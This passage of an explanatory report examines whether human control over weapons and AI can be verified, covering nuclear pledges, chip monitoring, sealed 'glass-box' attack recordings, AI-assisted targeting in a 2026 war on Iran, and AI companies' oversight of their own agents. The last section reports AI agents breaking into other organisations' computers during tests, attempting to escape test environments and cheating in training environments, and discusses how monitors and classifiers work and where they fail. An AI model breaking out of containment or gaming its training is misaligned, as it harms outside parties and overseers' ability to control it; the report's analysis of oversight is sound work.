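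Their model makes the first requirement precise. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that both sides gain by keeping the deal, *G* is how much better off the cheat would be after success than after being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, a deal can deter cheating if

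[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If the programme has a 20% chance of success in each period, the monitor must detect at least 50% of attempts. If that chance rises to 25%, the monitor must detect about 73%. A programme that is likely to succeed sooner therefore requires closer inspection, which usually reveals more information.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the office that concealed the weapons also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors who learned enough about that office to clear it would also have learned how to get past his guards. Saddam had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. US officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. An operator's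 refusal to open its procedures to an outsider is therefore weaker evidence of a false claim than it may seem.

States reached agreement when a narrower check was available. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not aircraft or armies. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Both came to reject the original US proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and settled on more limited ones, including a sensor at the exit of a missile factory that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

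These cases are good evidence that the conflict matters, but they don't show that it is always the main obstacle. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal largely because adequate inspection would reveal so much.

### Could inspectors check a launch procedure?

This theory suggests that decision procedures are among the hardest things to inspect. To confirm that no software can start a nuclear launch, an inspector would need to trace every route from the warning sensors to the missiles. The inspector would have to learn who can send orders, through which links, how long each step takes and what happens if the leader is dead. An enemy planning a surprise attack would want the same information, because it shows which links to cut.

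Spying from a distance helps less than it did with battleships, because a satellite cannot photograph an approval step. Cheating could also be quick if an update to the command software is enough to remove the person. The model also assumes that successful cheating becomes public, since a new weapon gives a state bargaining power only if its rivals know about it. But a state that let software make its launch decisions might not want to announce it, in which case monitoring would have to be even better.

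Some parts of a procedure are safer to show than others. In US launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the two key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A foreign inspector could confirm that in a few minutes and learn little of military use. But the officers turn their keys after receiving a valid order, so the position of the switches isn't evidence of how the order came about. Inspecting one room also can't rule out other ways to launch the missiles.

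On a more hopeful reading, the same model implies that a deal needs less monitoring if nobody is much tempted to cheat. Most leaders presumably want to keep control of their own nuclear weapons, whatever their rivals do. The main temptation to cheat comes from fear of losing the ability to retaliate. In the 1980s, that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to authorise the launch, so Perimeter may have kept a human in the loop. The Western public heard about it only in 1993, years after it had entered service.

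### Pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements, which differ in wording in ways that matter.

| Who made the statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
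| United States and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use |
| Russia, report for a 2026 treaty conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

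Pakistan supports the principle, and the list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. None of the statements provides for verification.

Suppose an AI system filters the warning data, estimates whether an attack is real and drafts three options, and a president then picks one. This arrangement fits the US-China statement, because a person makes the decision. It may violate the 2022 statement, which also covers the actions that inform the decision. The president would hold formal authority, but whoever or whatever selected the options could have much of the real authority.

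AI already helps inform decisions. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association. This does not prove that the United States has broken its pledge, because people may check every analysis, but outsiders have no way to find out whether they do.

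States also disagree about the vocabulary. Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found little clarity about what states mean by "human in the loop" or "human control". Until states agree on definitions, two of them could run very different systems and both claim to comply.

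The United Nations has asked for more openness, but not for inspections. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies, "without prejudice to national security". The resolution is not binding, and the national security condition would let a state withhold almost any detail an inspector might want.

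The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research school, describes their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. All three had already promised human control, so their votes are not evidence that they reject it.

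In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

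China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel would let one side ask the other to explain an alarming event, but it would not give either side a way to test the answer.

On 4 December 2026, the parties to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine of those states had boycotted the conference. Pledges of human control thus remain unverified, with no agreed definitions. According to the Arms Control Association's July review, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce them.

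In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses that agreements on AI limits would be difficult to verify and recommends that states limit themselves. Even an unverified pledge has some use, because it gives a legislature, an ally or a dissenting officer a published standard to cite. For example, patients are now suing UnitedHealth over its promise that physicians would decide, which was unverified when the company made it.

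### What monitoring AI chips could show

Researchers have also designed checks for agreements about AI itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider how rival states could confirm which AI models, data and code each other's data centres use, without stealing them. They cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of specialised chips running for months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

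| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record signs of activity, such as power use, while trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
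| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The first three layers depend on accounting for how chips are used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares jobs that account for 6.9 million. Inspectors repeat random parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust and confirm that the results match those declared. If a forbidden training run would need 5 million chip-hours, the 300,000 left undeclared are far too few. The inspectors must also confirm that there is no other, secret data centre.

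If the three technical layers worked, they could establish much more than the 1994 detargeting pledge did. One state could learn that another had trained the declared model on the declared data, and that the model had passed an agreed safety test. But Baker and colleagues warned in July 2025 that states could probably evade these layers until research had made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical access could replace some of the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. AI verification would then return to counting objects.

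Even perfect monitoring of chips would reveal little about who decides. Suppose a military AI system recommends a launch and waits for an officer's approval. The chips would run the same model on the same warning data whether the officer studied the recommendation or clicked without reading it. The approval would probably come from an ordinary computer outside the monitored data centre, and a script could send the same signal. Once trained, a system that advises a few commanders might also need only a handful of chips, well below the scale Baker and colleagues consider.

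Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. An AI model that summarises reports for a general could do the same work for a hospital, so an inspector who identified the model would still not know what authority its users had given it.

### Asking the people who were there

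Staff can describe things that chips do not record, such as whether an officer has time to question the machine's output, whether anyone has ever overruled it and what happened to the person who did. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews to check rules about models, data and code, but staff could also testify about decision procedures. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to work for a wide range of claims. The methods also need little new technology, so states could start using them sooner than the technical layers.

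An inspector might interview six officers separately and ask each to describe the last exercise in which the system gave bad advice. Honest accounts would differ in small ways but agree about who stopped the system. Officers who invented the exercise would need to agree on their stories in advance, including answers to questions they had not expected. The inspector could then compare the accounts with duty rosters and training records.

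Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when many people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 87% for 200 people and 5% for five. Automation may therefore make a violation harder to expose, because a few engineers can replace a large staff of analysts and officers. Those who remain may also be unusually loyal, since armed forces select nuclear personnel partly for reliability. Fear of prison also makes people less likely to speak.

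Insiders have revealed secrets like these before. Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from people who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. In Iraq, inspectors discovered parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one only after Saddam's son-in-law defected, according to Coe and Vaynman. A knowledgeable witness can reveal a great deal, but outsiders may have to wait a long time for one. The son-in-law left because of a family dispute, which was outside any verification system's control.

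Interviews can also expose too much, because an officer who explains how people check a launch recommendation may reveal how long the check takes and which warning sensors they trust least. Inspectors could limit themselves to an agreed list of questions, and an official from the host state could sit in and object to any others. That would protect the state's secrets, but the officer would have to describe any violation in front of a representative of the government that had ordered it.

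## Could states verify that a person ordered each attack?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the pledges about launch decisions have produced no events for outsiders to examine. Armed drones attack every day, and their attacks leave wreckage, video and computer records. Investigators therefore have more evidence, but they still have to find out whether a person or a program chose each target. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a person's decision.

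### Why inspecting the weapon fails

The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the only difference may be whether its software waits for a command. An inspector would see the same wings, cameras and missiles either way. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warns that a software switch might be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous.

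The inspector could ask to read the software, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks would know how to disguise its tanks. Even if a state agreed and the inspector found nothing suspicious, the state could load a different version later. Remote attestation could in principle detect the change, but the rival state would need to know the approved code, and the weapons would have to keep answering that state's queries during a war.

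A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mountings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, according to Altmann, and they won't give them up soon. Inspectors might instead look for signs that a state is developing autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful ones to need large-scale testing, which is hard to hide. A swarm designed to destroy air defences may still need such testing, but a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, as Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at people without help.

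All three researchers therefore propose checking attacks after they happen. Gubrud and Altmann rely on recordings that the attacking state makes, while Kallenborn relies mostly on evidence that others can collect.

### The glass-box scheme

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and start every attack, with an exception for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. A treaty organisation would check compliance. With the details Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works like this:

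1. The state records what happens at the operator's console. The recording includes what was on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator gives the order to fire, a device at the console computes a hash of the recording and stores it with the time. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
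3. A second device, on the weapon, detects the launch. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console sends its identifier to the weapon, which stores that too.
5. The treaty organisation collects the stored codes during regular inspections and checks that the devices still work. It could also download the codes over a secure link.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of selected attacks, computes their hashes and compares them with the codes it already holds.

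The devices are called "glass boxes" because everyone knows their hardware and software. The state keeps the recordings, so the treaty organisation learns nothing about an attack until the information has lost its military value. This delay partly addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem that an inspection which detects cheating may also reveal too much. Altmann expects the wait will rarely be much longer than a year.

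Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the codes would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but a list of times for each console would show how often a state attacks and which consoles it uses most. The extra cost should be small, because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

### One attack, second by second

Here is an invented attack by a drone on a vehicle, with shortened hashes.

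| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The console displays three vehicles | Nothing yet |
| 14:03:05 | The operator selects the second vehicle | Nothing yet |
| 14:03:40 | The operator presses "fire" | Console: 14:03:40 and the recording's hash, a3f9 |
| 14:03:42 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone: 14:03:42 and the hash of its own data, 6d20 |
| 14:03:44 | The console's identifier reaches the drone | Drone: the identifier, 14:03:40 and a3f9 |

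The console's timestamp is two seconds before the launch, so the command could have caused it. The identifier on the drone shows that it was in contact with that console around the time of the attack. If the treaty organisation requests the recording in November and its hash is still a3f9, nobody has edited it since the operator pressed "fire".

Now suppose the console recorded the command at 14:03:47, five seconds after the launch. If the clocks agreed, the command cannot have caused the launch. The drone may have fired by itself, and the operator may have pressed the button afterwards to produce a record. The clocks might also have disagreed, so inspectors would need to compare them on every visit. A launch can also come too soon after a command. If a command takes a second to reach the drone by satellite, a launch a tenth of a second after the command must have had another cause.

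Missing entries are harder to interpret. If the drone's box lists a launch for which no console has an identifier, either no registered console ordered the attack or a console's box failed. If a console has an identifier that the drone never received, the link between them probably broke. Jamming routinely breaks links in war, and it also gives states a good reason to build drones that need no operator. Innocent gaps would therefore be most common where a state has the most to gain from cheating.

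The email firm's gateway holds each email until an approval arrives, but the glass boxes only record attacks and do not prevent them. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the operator and commander carry physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. This would stop an honest state's drone from firing without the keys, but a state could bypass the lock because it builds the lock itself.

Gubrud and Altmann would let the drone's box detect the launch with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both. Because the state controls the weapon's signals, only a box with its own sensor would produce an independent record.

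Drones that explode on impact pose another problem because they destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station store both hashes. But the state could then supply both times from one building, and the time stamps would be reversed only if somebody had been careless. Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, and many of them are expendable.

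### How a state could cheat

A state could keep some armed drones off the treaty's register and fit no glass boxes to them. Investigators could not detect this from the stored hashes, just as they could not use a hash chain to find an email the agent never logged. They would have to start with an attack and look for a matching identifier.

Suppose a villager films a missile strike and can fix its time to within a minute either way. In a campaign with 1,000 attacks a day, attacks occur every 86 seconds on average. If they occur at random times, a two-minute window will contain at least one unrelated identifier about 75% of the time. Finding an identifier that matches the time of the video therefore means little until the state hands over the recording, which should show the same street. A crashed drone with no glass box would be much better evidence, because it would break the treaty no matter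 who was controlling it.

The hash stops a state from inventing a recording after somebody asks for one, but the state could still stage one during the attack, because the glass box hashes whatever the console sends it. A soldier might press "fire" whenever a light comes on, or software might generate the button press and add a prepared video of somebody's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's act.

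A state that staged the commands with real soldiers would at least lose much of what it gains from autonomy. Each command has to come before the launch, so the drone must wait for the soldier, and a large swarm would need many soldiers. Fake video would avoid both problems and is far easier to make than it was in 2013. The treaty organisation could interview the operators named in the recordings, as nuclear inspectors might interview launch officers. Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet studied cheating and its countermeasures systematically.

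States would also prefer to disclose the attacks that make them look best. Altmann would have the treaty organisation choose which attacks to check, either at random or because they looked suspicious. If it checked 100 attacks drawn at random from 13,000 and found a person in control of every one, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the 13,000, or 390 attacks, had no person in control. A state could still claim to have lost the most incriminating recordings, so the treaty should count a missing recording as a violation.

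Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only some details of an attack. This requires a small change to the scheme, because a single hash of a recording can only confirm the recording as a whole. If the glass box hashed the screen, the hands and the sensor data separately, the state could disclose the first two and withhold the sensor data. Investigators would then have to accept that the withheld data might contradict the rest.

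An operator who merely confirms a machine's choice could pass all of these checks. If the software finds and marks a vehicle and a soldier presses "fire" two seconds later, the hashes still match and the times are still in order. Gubrud and Altmann noticed a similar ambiguity in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person "selects" the target. The directive left unclear whether that person has to move a cursor to the target or can simply say "Go".

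Their own standard is much stricter. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. A commander who cannot tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment must hold fire. Few commanders who work from an AI-generated list of targets could meet that standard.

The recordings are considerably better than an approval log for judging such an operator. Investigators can see what was on the screen and for how long. They could also mix the same images with images of known civilian sites and ask other officers which ones they would attack. If those officers could not tell the operator's images from the civilian ones, the operator's approval cannot have been an informed judgement, however conscientious they were.

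### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn's approach does not depend on the attacker's cooperation. He suggests four kinds of evidence, and each is weaker than it first appears.

Speed is the simplest evidence. If a drone turns towards a vehicle a twentieth of a second after the vehicle leaves a tunnel, no person can have made that choice in time. But a person might have told the drone beforehand to attack any vehicle at that spot, and might have been watching, ready to abort the attack. Speed can therefore rule out a human in the loop for that vehicle, but not a human on the loop. This evidence also requires a sensor that recorded both the vehicle and the drone.

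A version of the throughput bound applies to swarms. If 300 drones attack together and the enemy has 30 operators, most of the drones cannot have had an operator's full attention. However, drones that follow programmed routes to fixed coordinates look much the same from the ground, and a person may have chosen every coordinate. Kallenborn therefore looks for drones that change their behaviour when something unexpected happens, which a fixed route cannot explain.

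Crashed drones may contain flight logs, images and video, though military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn says that a drone with no means of receiving commands was very probably autonomous, and that a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably was not. Both inferences seem too strong. A drone without a receiver may have flown to coordinates that a person entered, and an ordinary processor can recognise simple targets, as the paintball guns suggest. Kallenborn is more cautious about drones with an AI chip, because the chip may only steer the final approach to a target that a person picked.

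Intercepted orders could be the best evidence, because a commander might state outright that the drones are to choose their own targets. But intelligence agencies seldom publish intercepts, and other states cannot confirm the ones they do. A country's military doctrine is easier to obtain, though it shows only whether autonomous attacks would be plausible.

The best-known allegation shows why such disputes can be hard to resolve. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it. Wreckage could have confirmed that capability, but the dispute was over which mode the drone was in that day.

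Battlefield evidence and sealed recordings work better together. Altmann's reasons for the treaty organisation to demand a recording include implausibly fast reactions and swarms that would need too many operators. Without the recordings, Kallenborn expects his methods to deter only particularly egregious uses of autonomous weapons.

### A thousand targets in a day

There was no such treaty, and there were no sealed recordings, in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture, helps commanders identify targets, and suggests which unit and weapon to use. Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024 so that commanders could generate lists of targets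 and rank them by importance.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers, with Maven's help, struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing them one at a time, around the clock, would have allowed about 86 seconds per target. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which would have allowed just over four minutes each.

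These figures are weak evidence of how much human review each target received. Ten teams working in parallel could have spent over 14 minutes on each target on the first day. Planners may also have approved many targets weeks before the war. The bound can still help check a specific claim. If the Pentagon said that an officer had spent an hour on each target during those 24 hours, it would have needed at least 42 officers on duty around the clock, and Congress could ask for their names.

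Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike, and cites a researcher who worries that approval could become a formality. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Both accounts could be true even if a person clicked "approve" 13,000 times.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says a UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

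Outside investigators soon worked out whose missile it was. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments of one. ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Kallenborn recommends this kind of evidence, but a missile fragment cannot show who chose the target.

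The origin of the mistake is also fairly clear. The school was inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. A US intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody involved in the targeting saw the note.

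Accounts of AI's role differ:

- US officials told The New York Times that the error was probably "human error in wartime" and not a result of new technology, as Klare reports.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.
- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blames outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
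- Klare, writing in May, considered it unclear whether AI had played a role.
- David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision. EconoTimes does not present this as the finding of any inquiry.

Most of these statements could be true together. An outdated database entry could have led Maven to recommend the site, and an officer could then have approved it. The software would have correctly processed the data it was given, and the officials would be right that people had failed to update that data. The officer would have had formal authority over the strike, but the outdated entry would have done much to determine the outcome.

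An officer who carefully reviewed the target file might still have approved the strike on the school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. To find the error, someone would have had to compare old and new satellite images or look up the school, which had its own website.

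The US military has investigated its own strike on the school, and outsiders have had to wait for the results. On 12 March, over 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. US Central Command had declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July, a US official had told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school.

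Lawmakers demanded the findings again that month, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires an independent audit after a strike that causes grave civilian harm.

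### What recordings could have settled

If the United States had recorded the Minab attack as Gubrud and Altmann propose, the recordings would have answered some of the disputed questions better than others. A Tomahawk flies to programmed coordinates, so a treaty would have to say explicitly that their scheme covers it.

| Question | What the recordings would show |
|---|---|
| Did a person order the launch? | Probably yes or no, with a name and a time |
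| What did that person know? | What was on the screen, such as the site's label and the date of the image |
| How long did that person look? | The time spent at the console, but not any earlier review |
| Did Maven or a person first propose the site? | Nothing, unless the recording began when the site went on the list |
| Why did nobody act on the 2019 note? | Nothing |

The last two questions matter most for real authority, and the recordings would start too late to answer them. The scheme suits an operator who watches a vehicle through a drone's camera and decides within minutes. For targets that come from a database, a state would also have to record each target's history, including who or what proposed it, from which source, and when somebody last checked it. The state could hash every change to that history as it happened.

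Even the basic scheme would have let Congress confirm that any recording the Pentagon later released was the original, provided an outside party had received the hashes on 28 February. As things stand, Congress would have to take a released recording on trust. But the hashes could not have forced the Pentagon to release anything, so a treaty or a law would still have to set a deadline for releasing recordings.

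### What a supplier can see

Discussing the strike in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the use of Claude had not violated the company's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike.

Both statements can be true, since the first describes how the military is supposed to use Claude and the second concerns a particular attack. But someone who does not know what the model did in an attack would struggle to confirm that a person decided on it. Amodei's statement about human control is therefore weak evidence about Minab. It probably rests on the customer's assurances, which Anthropic has an interest in believing.

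Suppliers are sometimes in a better position than this. When Dai and colleagues tested coding agents, the model's supplier had stored a copy of every call in the main test. But a military customer may run the model on a classified network that the supplier cannot read. In this case, Claude was also one part of another company's product. Even a full set of calls would be limited evidence. Anthropic might see a request to rank 40 sites and Claude's answer, but not whether an officer then removed ten.

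Claude's part in the targeting is uncertain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ partly in wording, because a "point of interest" becomes a target when an officer approves it unchanged. Palantir is better placed to know, since the officers' clicks take place in its program, but only if the military lets it examine the logs.

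Any single supplier may also know only part of how the military uses AI. According to Klare, the US government has barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to take part in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited others, including OpenAI. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government then revealed in a court filing, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit, that the military had also used Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran. The government was willing to disclose this use of AI when it helped its case.

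A supplier that wants to check its customers' claims would have to negotiate for records before the sale. It could ask for a count of the targets that officers rejected, or for the right to have an auditor with a security clearance examine a random sample of the records. But a customer with several suppliers to choose from can easily refuse.

### What the Geneva talks left out

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, the chair of one of the convention's committees proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's 128 members met in November to decide on the proposal. They work by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

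The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft at about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

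A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

The experts can build on their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), but it contains nothing like the glass-box scheme. It does not mention verification, inspections or records of attacks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. Its closest provision to verification is a requirement that each state have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report on incidents. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab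 is an internal investigation of this sort, and its findings were still unpublished nearly eight months after the strike.

The draft's definition makes the lack of verification more serious. It covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A state could say its drones are outside the definition because a soldier confirms every target. Other states would have to take its word, so the fact hardest to check would determine whether the rules apply at all.

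The experts revised the draft before adopting it in September 2026. Their chair outlined the final version at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The outline lists measures on human control, risk and accountability but none on verification. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says it accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations.

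Supporters of a treaty could reply that a ban can work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the convention's ban on blinding lasers, although it has no compliance measures. But a blinding laser causes distinctive injuries that doctors can recognise. A missile causes the same injuries whether an officer or a program chose the target, so violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be much easier to hide.

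Altmann suggests that states could start sealing records of their attacks voluntarily, to build confidence before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold hashes of the recordings and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. Two rival states could set this up between themselves, so neither Russia nor the United States could veto it in Geneva.

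## Can auditors check what AI companies say about oversight of their own agents?

Some AI companies have let outside reviewers examine how they supervise their own agents, although no treaty lets outsiders see how an army picks its targets. The companies use these agents to write code and to help train and test new models. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, so the quality of that supervision also matters to people who have never dealt with either company.

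### What Anthropic says a person does

Anthropic described its controls in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing its first break-ins. Most of the controls are automatic, and several rely on a classifier, here an AI model that judges whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable.

| Agents' work | Automatic control | Human step that Anthropic mentions |
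|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | A classifier blocks attempts to escape the test environment and ends the task | A person receives an alert |
| Higher-risk training | A similar classifier watches the training environments | People review some paused environments before training resumes |
| Most other internal work by its most advanced agents | Monitors check records afterwards | None |
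| The most autonomous internal work | Isolation from other systems, or a classifier that checks actions | None |
| Changes to infrastructure code | An automated review before the change takes effect | None |

Under these controls, the agent never has to wait for a person to approve an action. During a test, the classifier stops the action and ends the run, and the person alerted can decide only what happens next. This may well be safer than asking people to approve every step, since testers in Anthropic's own study refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. But it is at most a human on the loop, and much of the internal work is checked after the agent has acted.

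People still hold authority over these agents because they choose what the classifier blocks, which work it covers and who may switch it off. To find out who holds that authority, an auditor should start by asking for the names of the people who make these choices. Anthropic was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could still do so in August.

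Anthropic describes one task in which people make the judgement. When automated monitors flag a training environment as flawed, for example because a model can cheat in it, a person decides whether the warning is correct. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training too long. An outsider who knew only that a person had reviewed each warning would have had no reason to suspect these mistakes.

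Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, has an appendix on monitoring that separates checks made after the fact from measures that can block an action. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic wrote all of it, so an outsider needs some way to tell whether the controls work as described.

### What METR's reviewers saw

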